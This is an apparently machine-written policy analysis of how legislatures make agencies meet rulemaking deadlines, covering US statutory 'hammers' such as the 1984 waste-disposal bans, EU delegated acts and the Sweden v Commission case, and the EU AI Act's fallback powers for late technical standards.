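A second problem with Section 216 was that FERC could issue permits only within corridors designated by the Department of Energy. The department had designated two in 2007, one in the mid-Atlantic states and one covering parts of California and Arizona. In *California Wilderness Coalition v. Department of Energy* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out both because the department had not properly consulted the affected states on the congestion study behind the designations and had not studied the designations' environmental effects. Without a corridor, FERC could not issue a permit however long a state delayed.

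Congress dealt with the *Piedmont* problem in the 2021 infrastructure law by letting FERC step in when a state had denied an application, as well as when it had made no decision within a year. The law also let the Department of Energy designate corridors where it expected future congestion. When FERC acts after a denial, it is reviewing the state's decision, whereas under the original trigger it only filled in for a state that had not made one.

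FERC updated its rules in May 2024. It had proposed to let a builder start the preliminary federal process while the state was still considering the application, which would have saved time if the state later refused. Many states objected, and the final rule kept the one-year wait.

In December 2024 the Department of Energy picked three possible corridors for further review, around Lake Erie, in the Southwest and on tribal lands. In August 2026, under a new administration, it dropped all three. Its *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026) cited local communities' concerns and called the designation process ineffective. No corridor had existed since 2011, so FERC had never been able to use the power that Congress repaired in 2021.

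Congress has since changed the law again, evidently because it decided that the 2005 arrangement was not enough. In October 2026, DiGangi reported in *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* that a Senate bill would abolish the corridors and let FERC permit lines that are in the public interest. President Trump signed a broad permitting law on December 3 (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). It expands federal authority over interstate transmission, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026).

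### Why the FCC could act and FERC could not

WorldCom needed only a state refusal and a petition to start the FCC's 90-day period. The builder of a power line may have just as much money at stake, but it could not start the federal process until the Department of Energy had designated a corridor, and the department had no deadline for doing so. A private party's power to give notice is therefore of little use if an official controls an earlier step.

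The FCC's decision to take over was also simple, because it only had to determine whether the state had acted. In Virginia, that meant reading the state's own order. The FCC faced the difficult questions about networks and prices after it had taken the case. FERC had to resolve much harder questions before it could issue a permit, including whether a line would significantly reduce congestion and whether it suited national energy policy. Opponents could have contested each of those findings in court.

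How much the state stood to lose also mattered. The FCC took over individual contract disputes, and the terms it imposed bound a handful of companies. A power line permit affects landowners and towns along the whole route, so federal siting attracted organized opposition before FERC had issued any permits. One of the groups in *Piedmont* was an association of seven New York counties and four community organizations that feared lower land values and the forced sale of property. The states also wanted to keep their authority over power line siting, and sixteen went to court to stop FERC from overruling them. Virginia, by contrast, had told telephone companies to take their disputes to the FCC.

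## Statutory rules that apply when an agency misses its deadline

A federal takeover needs a second regulator with the staff and the will to do the work. Congress can avoid that need by writing a fallback rule into the statute that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. This is called a statutory default, or hammer provision. A 1984 hazardous waste law included hammers, and the EPA met the deadlines that carried the harshest default. A 1990 food labeling law included another, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) missed the deadline, and its proposed rules became final for about two months.

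### How agencies treat ordinary deadlines

Most statutory deadlines come with no default outcome that applies if the agency misses them. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) studied federal rulemaking from the late 1980s to 2003. About 8 percent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and the EPA had the most, with over 600. Agencies met only 27 percent of these deadlines. The average rulemaking took 511 days, and a deadline shortened it by about 100 days, other things being equal. Agencies with a deadline were also more likely to issue interim final rules, which usually take effect before the public has commented.

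Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, found a higher success rate, between 46 and 51 percent, for deadlines from 1995 to 2014. Atherley counted interim rules as final ones, which may explain part of the difference. Agencies met nearly 80 percent of court-set deadlines. Judges can enforce their own orders, but these deadlines may also be easier to meet because agencies negotiate many of them in settlements.

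GAO found in 2005 that the EPA had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions (76 percent) required by the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018).

### The 1984 bans on burying hazardous waste

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave the EPA 18 months to write the main rules on hazardous waste. The agency took until 1980 to issue the first large set and until 1982 to issue landfill standards. In 1983 its administrator, Anne Gorsuch Burford, resigned during a dispute with Congress over toxic waste cleanup. By then many members of Congress had lost patience with the EPA's pace and no longer trusted its leaders to be strict with industry.

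Congress therefore wrote much of the regulation itself in the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a legal article, compares many passages to "a package of new regulations issued by an executive agency". EPA (1984) remarked on the bill's "numerous tight deadlines" when President Reagan signed it. Mastrodimos (2023) notes that a court later counted at least 44. Only some had hammers. The court was hearing a case about rules on underground waste tanks. The EPA had missed the deadline for those rules, and that deadline had no hammer.

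The strictest hammers applied to land disposal, which includes putting waste in landfills, ponds and wells. For each group of wastes, Congress set a date when land disposal would be banned unless the EPA had acted. The EPA could keep land disposal legal by setting treatment standards, which require companies to make a waste less toxic and less likely to spread before disposing of it. Congress named the first two groups of wastes and told the EPA to divide the rest, more than 500 waste codes, into thirds with separate deadlines.

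| Wastes | Deadline | Default | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Full ban | Published a rule on November 7, 1986 |
| "California list" (liquids containing metals, cyanides or strong acids, among others) | July 8, 1987 | Full ban | Published a rule on July 8, 1987 |
| First third | August 8, 1988 | Interim restriction | Published a rule for some of the wastes on August 17, 1988 |
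| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Interim restriction | Published a rule for some of the wastes on June 23, 1989 |
| Last third and any wastes left over | May 8, 1990 | Full ban | Issued a rule on May 8, 1990 |

The first four publication dates come from a federal list that J. J. Keller, a compliance company, reproduces. EPA (1990) announced the fifth rule on the final day.

The interim restriction, known as a soft hammer, still let companies put the waste in a landfill or pond if the site met the law's standards for new facilities, such as double liners. The company that produced the waste also had to certify that it had looked for treatment and found no other practical option. The restriction could last only until May 8, 1990, when a full ban would apply to every waste that still had no standard.

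Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* reported that the EPA missed the first two of the three later deadlines. The agency issued rules around both dates, but they left many wastes without standards and so subject to the soft hammer. The EPA finished the backlog on the day the full ban was due.

Within the same program, then, the EPA finished on time when delay would have meant a ban and left work undone when it would not. Five deadlines are not much evidence, and the first two groups contained far fewer wastes than the thirds did. But the EPA had more to do for May 1990 than for either soft deadline, and it still finished on time.

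The threat of a ban also gave industry a reason to want the EPA to finish its rules. A company that buries waste can carry on as before when an agency misses an ordinary deadline, but under the 1984 law it could have lost the use of its landfill as soon as the deadline passed. Congress softened this default by letting the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a particular waste.

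### Food labels and the deadline of November 1992

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which became law on November 8, 1990, required nutrition information on most packaged foods and restricted the health claims companies could print on them. It gave the FDA 12 months to propose rules and 24 months to finish them. If the FDA missed the second deadline, its proposed rules would count as final. Congress did not have to agree on the details of this default, because the FDA would write them.

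The FDA published its main proposals on November 27, 1991, nearly three weeks late. Over the next year it held three public hearings and reviewed more than 40,000 comments. The final obstacle was a dispute with the Agriculture Department, which regulates meat and had agreed to use the same labels. The FDA wanted labels to show the amount of each nutrient as a percentage of what a person needs in a day. The department complained that the percentages would confuse people because their needs differ. Consumer groups and members of Congress accused the department of protecting the meat industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush to Seek to End Feud Over Food Labeling Rules* (1992).

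The two departments did not settle the matter in time, and the White House let the deadline pass. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Label Rules Take Effect as Dietary Fat Dispute Is Unsettled* (1992) that the year-old proposals became final without the refinements that health officials and food companies had recommended. Bush arranged to meet both secretaries on November 30. The government announced new final rules on December 2, according to FDA (1992), and published them on January 6, 1993, 59 days after the deadline.

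On the same day, the FDA revoked the rules that had become final in November, which no company had yet had to follow. It did not ask for comments first, because it thought further delay would leave companies unsure which labels to print. In its *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), the FDA wrote that the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose" by getting all sides to resolve their differences.

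The FDA was judging its own performance, but Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, studied how the agency wrote the rules and largely agreed with its assessment. The FDA habitually missed deadlines, but it came close to meeting this one. Magill also found that the hammer strengthened the agency's position with food companies and the rest of the executive branch. Opponents could not keep the old labels by blocking the final rules, because the proposed rules would then take effect.

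If the default is the agency's own proposal, the agency can propose the rules it wants, even weak ones, and let the deadline pass without answering the comments. The 1990 hammer worked as well as it did because the FDA wanted to overhaul food labels and believed it could improve on its first draft. The trade newsletter The Tan Sheet reported that Congress soon used the same device for dietary supplements, with a deadline at the end of 1993.

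### Rushed rules and neglected work

Hammers make agencies hurry, which may lead to bad rules. Magill found that the FDA arguably had too little time to resolve some scientific issues, and that it passed decisions down to lower-level staff and neglected other duties. But neither the default rule nor the hurried one has to be permanent. The FDA replaced the November rules within two months, and an agency can amend its own rule later, although it will then have no deadline.

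The objection that deadlines make agencies neglect other duties is harder to answer. Gersen and O'Connell point out that deadlines move resources away from work without deadlines. The D.C. Circuit gave a similar reason in 1991 when it refused to order the FDA to decide an overdue generic drug application, since the order would have moved every other applicant back one place in line. Congress is entitled to set an agency's priorities, and hammers do that clearly if there are only a few of them. If one law sets dozens of deadlines, the agency may also need more staff.

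In *Compelling Compliance*, Sylvester (2024) objects to the defaults themselves. Congress delegates rulemaking partly because it lacks technical expertise, so a default it writes may be poor, and the agency may miss the deadline through no fault of its own. Members of Congress would also have to agree on the text. In *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984*, Ottinger calls passage of the 1984 amendments "a remarkable feat", which suggests that Congress could not easily repeat it.

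Sylvester prefers that judges order an agency to act whenever it misses a statutory deadline. Some federal appeals courts already do this, but the D.C. Circuit treats the missed date as one consideration among several. The high success rate of court-set deadlines gives this proposal some support. But somebody has to sue first, which can take years while the public has no new rule. The judge also cannot tell the agency what the rule should contain.

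Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, has a reasonable answer to the complaint about drafting. The default can be a single number, because the agency may replace it with something better. Legislators who dislike the number can still vote for the bill and argue for changes during the rulemaking.

### How strict the default has to be

Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict requirements for checking that borrowers could repay. The requirements would take effect automatically if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not issue its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders responded with data and detailed arguments, and the bureau adjusted its limits on fees for small loans. Nobody sued, and mortgage industry groups later urged the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

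Merchants pay banks a fee whenever a customer uses a debit card. Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep these fees "reasonable and proportional" to the banks' costs but set no number. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment and then settled on 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the amount. Merchants who wanted a lower cap sued and lost. In a later suit, a federal court in North Dakota threw out the rule in 2025, and by early 2026 the case was on appeal. If the ruling is upheld, the statute has no cap to replace the rule. Lipton suggests that a default cap of 10 cents would have given banks a reason to defend the rule, and warns that Congress will be tempted to leave hard decisions about AI to agencies without setting a default.

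Lipton works at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and favors stronger regulation. The two cases also differ in other ways, since the crisis had made loose mortgage lending very hard to defend. But simple arithmetic supports the main point. Let *R* be the cost of the agency's rule to a company, *D* the cost of the default, *q* the chance that a court strikes down the rule, and *F* the cost of suing. Without a default, the company gains from suing if

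*q* × *R* > *F*.

If the default applies once the rule is gone, the company gains only if

*q* × (*R* − *D*) > *F*.

In an invented example, a rule costs a company 20, a lawsuit against it costs 2, and the chance of winning is 40 percent. Without a default, the company can expect to save 8 by suing, well above the 2 it would spend on the suit. With a default that costs 18, the expected saving falls to 0.8, and the company does better to accept the rule. A default can therefore discourage lawsuits even if it is slightly milder than the rule. But the statute should say that the default also applies when a court strikes down a rule. If the text mentions only a missed deadline, a company could argue that the default does not apply because the agency issued its rule on time.

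Companies will want the agency to finish only if the default is worse for them than the rule would be. Otherwise they gain from every month of delay. The agency also has to want to avoid the default. It might let the deadline pass if it opposes regulation and the default is lax, or if it is zealous and the default is strict. The ban on land disposal was unattractive to both sides, because companies would have had nowhere to put some of their waste and the EPA would have had to enforce a ban that many could not obey.

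The default must still be mild enough for the government to let it take effect, as Sylvester points out. Starting in May 2008, federal agencies were supposed to reject, at airports and elsewhere, driver's licenses that did not meet the security standards of the REAL ID Act of 2005. That would have kept many travelers off planes. The government repeatedly postponed enforcement, eventually until May 2025. Companies that expect this kind of reprieve have much less reason to help an agency finish its rule.

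The agency that missed the deadline usually has to enforce the default rule as well. If it lacked the staff to write its own rule, it may also lack the inspectors to enforce the one Congress wrote. The hazardous waste law partly addresses this by letting citizens sue companies that break it.

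## Delegated acts in the European Union

Congress sometimes writes a fallback rule in case an agency does nothing, while EU lawmakers more often reserve the right to take a task back. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, pass most EU laws together and let the European Commission, the EU's executive, fill in many of the details. Either can usually revoke that power at any time, but the Commission can leave it unused for years without losing it. When the Commission missed a 2013 deadline for criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals, Sweden sued and won, and the criteria still came nearly four years late.

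### What Article 290 allows

Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) allows a law to give the Commission power to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that law. The measures the Commission adopts under this power, called delegated acts, are binding. Parliament and the Council must make the essential choices themselves. For example, they can ban hormone-disrupting substances from disinfectants and let the Commission set the scientific criteria for identifying these substances, but they cannot let the Commission decide whether to have a ban. Each law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation.

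Implementing acts are separate from delegated acts. The Commission, or occasionally the Council, adopts them so that every member state applies an EU law in the same way. Committees of national representatives scrutinize the Commission's drafts, and Parliament has no veto.

Lawmakers can reserve the right to object to delegated acts, in which case an act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within a set time. Gallinella (2025), in *Executive Accountability in Times of Crisis*, gives two months as the normal period, though Article 97 of the EU AI Act allows three months and an extension of three more. Lawmakers can also reserve the right to revoke the delegation.

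Objecting and revoking both require large majorities. Parliament needs the votes of more than half of all its members, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Council needs a qualified majority, which here means 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

### An idle power renews itself

Many delegations last five years and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. A clause from 2013, which the legal information service Better Regulation reproduces, works the same way with a four-year term that began on May 15, 2013. The Commission had to report on the delegation by mid-August 2016, nine months before the term ended, and Parliament and the Council had until mid-February 2017 to oppose an extension. If neither did, the power continued until May 2021, when it could renew again.

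Unlike a sunset clause, this clause lets the power continue if lawmakers do nothing. Lawmakers can use the report to ask what the Commission has done, but the renewal does not depend on the answer. The Commission could report that it had adopted no acts and still keep the power for another term.

Some laws delegate power to the Commission indefinitely. The EU's data protection law of 2016, for example, empowered it to standardize icons that would show people how companies use their data. The Commission still has this power, though it appears never to have used it.

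If the Commission keeps writing rules that lawmakers dislike, they can revoke its power to write more. Under the data protection law, which Algolia's *CHAPTER X Delegated acts and implementing acts* reproduces, revocation would not affect delegated acts already in force.

If the Commission has written nothing, revocation makes matters worse, because the Commission can no longer write the missing rule under the delegation. Parliament and the Council could put the rule into the law itself, but in most fields only the Commission, which neglected the task, can formally propose EU legislation. They can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can decline if it gives reasons.

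The threat of revocation is also unlikely to make the Commission act. The Commission loses almost nothing if lawmakers take away a power it does not want to use, so *L* in the earlier inequality is close to zero.

### How often lawmakers object

In *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, Kaeding and Stack (2016) counted vetoes between 2006 and 2016. Parliament blocked five delegated acts and eight measures under an older procedure with similar veto rights, together less than 0.8 percent of its files. The Council blocked two delegated acts and 12 measures under the older procedure, or 0.2 percent of its cases. Gallinella reports that the Commission adopts more than a hundred delegated acts a year.

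Kaeding and Stack offer two explanations for the low number of vetoes, drawn from research on a similar veto that Congress had until 1983. The first is that a veto takes a lot of work, because members have to build support in committee and then in the full Parliament, often on a technical subject and against a tight deadline. The second is that the Commission dislikes public conflict with Parliament, so it tends to accommodate members' demands before a vote. If so, the veto has influence even when Parliament doesn't use it. But these negotiations happen in private, and Kaeding and Stack present the idea as a subject for further research. As with the EPA's power to withdraw state water programs, the threat could be effective or empty, and the low count isn't enough to tell which.

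Lawmakers have often waived part of their time for scrutiny. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, which covers 2019 to 2024, reports that Parliament adopted a "high number" of early non-objections, which let an act take effect before the objection period ends. Gallinella found that neither Parliament nor the Council objected to any of the delegated acts adopted to manage the Covid-19 pandemic. Ten of those acts went through an urgent procedure, in which lawmakers can object only after an act takes effect. Some were in force two weeks after negotiations began. Gallinella thinks the lack of objections reflects either great trust in the Commission or "bureaucratic collusion".

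Successful vetoes can concern fairly minor subjects. In May 2015 Parliament rejected a delegated act on import licenses for ethyl alcohol by 486 votes to 164, according to Parltrack's *Ethyl alcohol of agricultural origin* (2015). A much more prominent attempt failed in July 2022, after the Commission had classified some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. According to Krenn (2022), 278 members voted to object and 328 voted against, with 33 abstentions. Parliament then had 705 members, so an objection needed 353 votes and would have failed even if every abstainer had supported it. Austria asked the EU's courts to annul the act, and the General Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

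Revocations appear to be even rarer. Nobody seems to have published a count, and none of the disputes described here led to a revocation. Parliament has instead tried to limit the Commission's power at the drafting stage. In one resolution, which Parltrack summarizes, it asked for delegations to last "only for a limited period of time". A time limit does little about the Commission's inaction if the delegation then renews automatically, and Parliament can veto only acts that the Commission has adopted.

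### The missing criteria for hormone disruptors

Biocides, such as disinfectants, wood preservatives and rat poison, are products that control harmful organisms. A 2012 EU regulation bars, in principle, the approval of a biocide's active substance if the substance disrupts the hormone system in ways that may harm people. The regulation required the Commission to adopt, by December 13, 2013, delegated acts with scientific criteria for identifying these substances.

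The Commission published draft criteria. In the summer of 2013, critics said the draft had no basis in science and would affect trade within the EU, and the Commission did not adopt it. Sweden expressed concern in October. A 2016 note by the Council of the EU's lawyers, *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission*, gives the Commission's replies. In February 2014, two months after the deadline, the Commission wrote that it planned an impact assessment and a public consultation. Sweden also formally requested action, and in May the Commission answered that the work was still going on. *European Commission 'Breached Law' on EDCs Criteria Definition Delay*, by the campaign group Health Care Without Harm Europe, blames the impact assessment on lobbying by industry and pesticide groups.

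Sweden sued the Commission on July 4, 2014, asking the court to declare that the Commission should have used its delegated power. Denmark, Finland, France and the Netherlands joined the case on Sweden's side, as did Parliament and the Council, the two institutions that had delegated the power.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled for Sweden on December 16, 2015, two years and three days after the deadline. The court found that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt the criteria by the date in the regulation, according to its press release, *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015). The Commission had argued that the deadline was only a target, but lawmakers had never changed the date, and the Commission had never proposed that they should.

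The judges also rejected the Commission's reasons for the delay. Criticism of the draft criteria did not affect the duty to meet the deadline. Parliament and the Council had already weighed trade against health and the environment when they passed the regulation, and the Commission could not reopen that decision. The regulation did not require an impact assessment, and even a mandatory one would not have excused the Commission from meeting the deadline.

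The Commission presented new draft criteria in June 2016. Roger (2017), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, criticized them and suggested that the court "may need to strike back later". The Commission adopted the final criteria, Delegated Regulation 2017/2100, on September 4, 2017, almost 21 months after the judgment and nearly three years and nine months after the deadline. The criteria applied from June 7, 2018.

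A parallel set of criteria for pesticides took even longer. In October 2017 Parliament vetoed the Commission's draft under the older procedure because it exempted some pesticides that work by disrupting the hormones of insects and other pests. The Commission adopted a revised version in April 2018. In Parliament's view the veto improved the rule, but it also left the EU without one for another six months.

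Until the Commission adopted the criteria, the biocides regulation treated a substance as a hormone disruptor if it met the existing definitions of both a suspected carcinogen and a suspected danger to reproduction. This interim rule was a statutory default like those in American law, though a crude one, because a substance can disrupt hormones without meeting either definition. It reduced the harm from the delay but did not make the Commission finish on time.

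### What a failure-to-act case can deliver

Sweden brought its case under Article 265, which lets an EU court declare that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act and give it two months to define its position. The Commission argued that its May 2014 reply was enough to block the case. The General Court disagreed, because telling Sweden that work was continuing did not end the failure to act. Without that ruling, an institution could avoid a lawsuit by sending regular progress reports.

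Article 266 obliges an institution that loses such a case to take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. The judgment in Sweden's case established that the Commission was breaking the law and had no valid excuse, which probably made further delay more embarrassing. But the criteria came so much later that it is hard to say how much time the case saved.

The court could not write the criteria or transfer the task to Sweden. It also could not set a new deadline, as American judges do when the EPA misses an air pollution deadline. EU courts can fine a member state that ignores a judgment, but the treaty has no equivalent penalty for the Commission. If the Commission had still done nothing, Sweden's main option would have been to sue again.

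Far fewer people can bring such a case than can sue the EPA. Member states and EU institutions can challenge a failure to adopt general rules, but a private person can usually challenge only an institution's failure to adopt a measure that concerns them directly. This excludes most campaign groups and companies waiting for a general rule. The General Court describes these actions as "comparatively rare".

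The wording of the delegation matters too. Sweden won because the regulation stated that the Commission "shall" adopt the criteria and set a deadline. If a law only empowers the Commission to adopt a measure, the Commission can decide not to, and it has no duty that a court could enforce.

### The financial rules postponed in 2025

The Commission has since postponed delegated acts on a much larger scale. EU financial laws leave many details to "Level 2" measures, which include both delegated and implementing acts. CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2* reports that laws passed between 2019 and 2024 gave the Commission 430 powers or duties to adopt such measures. In a letter of October 1, 2025, the Commission classed 115 of them as "non-essential".

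The European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025) states that the Commission will not adopt the de-prioritised acts before October 1, 2027. Where a law sets a deadline, the Commission will propose to change or repeal it. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non essential level 2 acts* (2025) attributes the delay to high compliance costs and regulatory complexity for the industry.

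The word "non-essential" is a little confusing here, because Article 290 allows the Commission to deal only with non-essential elements of a law. The Commission means that the main laws can function without these measures. That may well be true of many of them, and a bank gains little from another reporting template. However, the Commission is legally required to adopt some of the 115. The letter's annex sorts them by whether the law uses "shall" or "may" and by whether it sets a deadline.

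A promise to propose a new deadline does not change the old one. Under the reasoning in Sweden's case, the Commission breaks the law whenever it misses a binding deadline that Parliament and the Council have not yet amended. A member state could sue, but it would have to want the missing rule enough to go to court, and it might not have the allies Sweden had.

The Commission says it acted "in consultation with" Parliament and the Council, and neither seems to have publicly opposed the decision. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's letter on de-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025) lists the letter among the papers for a meeting of the Council's Financial Services Committee on October 8. Two months later, the finance ministers adopted the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on simplifying the Union’s financial services regulation* (2025). They asked for "fewer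 and clearer empowerments", wanted delegated acts "used more sparingly", and warned that simplification should not lead to deregulation, but they did not mention the 115 measures.

Parliament's response was just as general. In March 2026 it adopted a resolution on EU lawmaking by 493 votes to 92, with 44 abstentions. According to European Parliament's *European Union regulatory fitness and subsidiarity and proportionality*, members wanted the Commission to use delegated acts judiciously, for technical matters and with clear deadlines. Agence Europe's *European Parliament's Environment Committee asks Jessika Roswall* reports a more specific question from June 2025, when the committee's chair, Antonio Decaro, wrote to the environment commissioner to ask how the Commission chose which delegated and implementing acts in the committee's field would get priority.

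One reasonable defense of the postponement is that Parliament and the Council granted these powers, so if they now agree that a measure is unnecessary, delaying it is hardly neglect. But the Commission consulted them without a vote and announced the decision in a letter to financial regulators. If Parliament and the Council had changed the law themselves, they could have done so in public, with proposed amendments and a recorded result. Companies and consumers who had relied on the original deadlines had no comparable chance to object.

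In an April 2026 communication, the European Commission promised to seek new powers to adopt delegated and implementing acts only where they are "strictly necessary". With fewer duties to adopt such acts, the Commission could miss fewer deadlines without writing any more rules.

### When member states may act again

EU law allows regulatory power to return to the member states. In areas of shared competence, such as the environment, consumer protection and the internal market, both the EU and its member states may legislate. Under Article 2(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the states may act only to the extent that the EU has not, but they may act again to the extent that the EU "has decided to cease exercising its competence".

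Power therefore returns to the member states only through a decision. Declaration 18, which their governments attached to the treaties, gives the example of EU institutions repealing a law. A missed deadline does not return power, because the law remains in force and still covers the subject. The biocides regulation continued to govern the approval of active substances while the Commission had no criteria, so Sweden could not set its own.

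Under the 2016 chemicals amendments, an American state can be in a stronger position than Sweden was, because a missed EPA deadline is enough to let the states regulate again. A court confirmed that the European Commission had missed its deadline, but neither the missed deadline nor the judgment gave Sweden any power to regulate.

The scope of an EU law is open to some dispute. Under Protocol 25 to the treaties, EU action in an area of shared competence displaces the states only on the matters the EU law governs. A state could argue that a missing delegated act leaves such a matter open. The argument is weak where the law has assigned the matter to the Commission, since the law then settles who may decide it. It is stronger where the law never dealt with the matter, but in that case the state's power to act does not depend on the Commission missing a deadline.

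A member state that wanted its power back would normally need Parliament and the Council to repeal or amend the law. Declaration 18 notes that the Council may ask the Commission to propose repealing a law, but the Commission commits only to giving such a request "particular attention".

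## Fallback powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards bodies and a code of practice. If either is late or inadequate, the European Commission can write rules itself, but by December 2026 it had not used this power. The code came out in time, but most of the standards did not, and in July 2026 Parliament and the Council postponed the rules that depended on them by up to 16 months.

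The Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have separate obligations, with extra ones for the most capable models because they may pose "systemic risk".

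### What the Commission can change

The Commission can amend or supplement parts of the Act by delegated act. *Article 97* lists the powers.

| Subject | Provisions | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | 7(1), 7(3) | Add, change or remove uses in Annex III |
| Exemptions | 6(6), 6(7) | Change the conditions under which a system in Annex III escapes the high-risk rules |
| Systemic risk | 51(3), 52(4) | Change the computing threshold and the other criteria |
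| Documents and checks | 11(3), 43(5), 43(6), 47(5), 53(5), 53(6) | Update what companies must document and how they show compliance |
| Overlap with product laws (added in 2026) | 2(13) | Limit requirements that another EU law already covers |
| Testing bodies (added in 2026) | 30(2) | Update the categories of AI that a body can apply to assess |

The original powers run for five years from August 1, 2024, and the two newer ones for five years from July 27, 2026. Each term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. For the original powers, the Commission's report is due around the start of November 2028, and the deadline for objecting is about six months later.

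As of December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers. Its online edition of the Act lists only one source of amendments, a 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission says it must review the list of high-risk uses every year, but a review need not lead to a change.

Leaving a power unused has different effects in different parts of the Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws and bills. Because developers keep using more computing power, this threshold covers more models each year if it stays the same. If the list of high-risk uses isn't updated, it leaves out any dangerous use that nobody thought of in 2024.

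### The late standards

A company can show that it meets the high-risk requirements by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks each standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for these standards, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

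In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Euronews (2025) reports that CEN-CENELEC, a body of 34 national standards organizations, had warned in April 2025 that the work would run into 2026. Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the subject's complexity, limited resources and the need for consensus in a very large committee.

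The Act has a fallback for this situation. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of compliance. A company that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. A recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces calls them an "exceptional fall back solution". The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out two conditions:

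- the standards bodies have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, delivered something that does not match it, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights;
- the Official Journal has no reference to a suitable standard, and nobody expects one "within a reasonable period".

CEN and CENELEC met the first condition when they missed their deadline. The second is much looser, because standards bodies can give the Commission a reason to wait by repeatedly promising a standard for the following year. The Commission judges for itself whether both conditions hold, and even then it "may" act but is not required to.

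The Commission also controls the first step, which is to request standards. By October 2026 it had not requested any for general-purpose models, so no standards body could have missed a deadline for them, and Article 41 could not yet apply.

In October 2025 the Commission made clear that it did not plan to use the fallback. *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, October 15, 2025) reported that officials had told EU lawmakers they lacked the time and resources to write common specifications. The Commission planned non-binding guidelines instead, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. It lacked the capacity to use its power to step in, much as the EPA has few spare staff to run a state's water program.

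The Commission must also consult an advisory forum when it drafts common specifications. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum held its second meeting on November 16, 2026 and only then adopted its rules of procedure. The forum could therefore have given little help when the standards were first due.

There is a reasonable case for delaying common specifications. The Commission must repeal them once a standard covers the same requirements, so companies might have to adapt to two sets of documents within a year or two. But the Commission would already have had some knowledge to draw on in writing them, since its officials attend the drafting committee's meetings as observers.

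Meanwhile, at a meeting on October 14–16, 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the package also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several members of the drafting committee warned it could undermine consensus. As of early 2026, some of the standards were not due until April 2027.

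The first harmonised standard appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management, which is not among the high-risk requirements for which Article 41 allows common specifications. The other standards were still in preparation that month.

In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changing the EU's general rules on standards to set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The change could affect many industries, because ten EU product laws already provide for common specifications, according to *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium.

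### The code of practice

The second fallback concerns general-purpose models. Developers must document how they built these models, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these obligations, which bind developers whether or not they sign the code.

Article 56 required the code to be ready by May 2, 2025. If it could not be finished by August 2, or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules. These would have bound every developer, including those that refused to sign a code.

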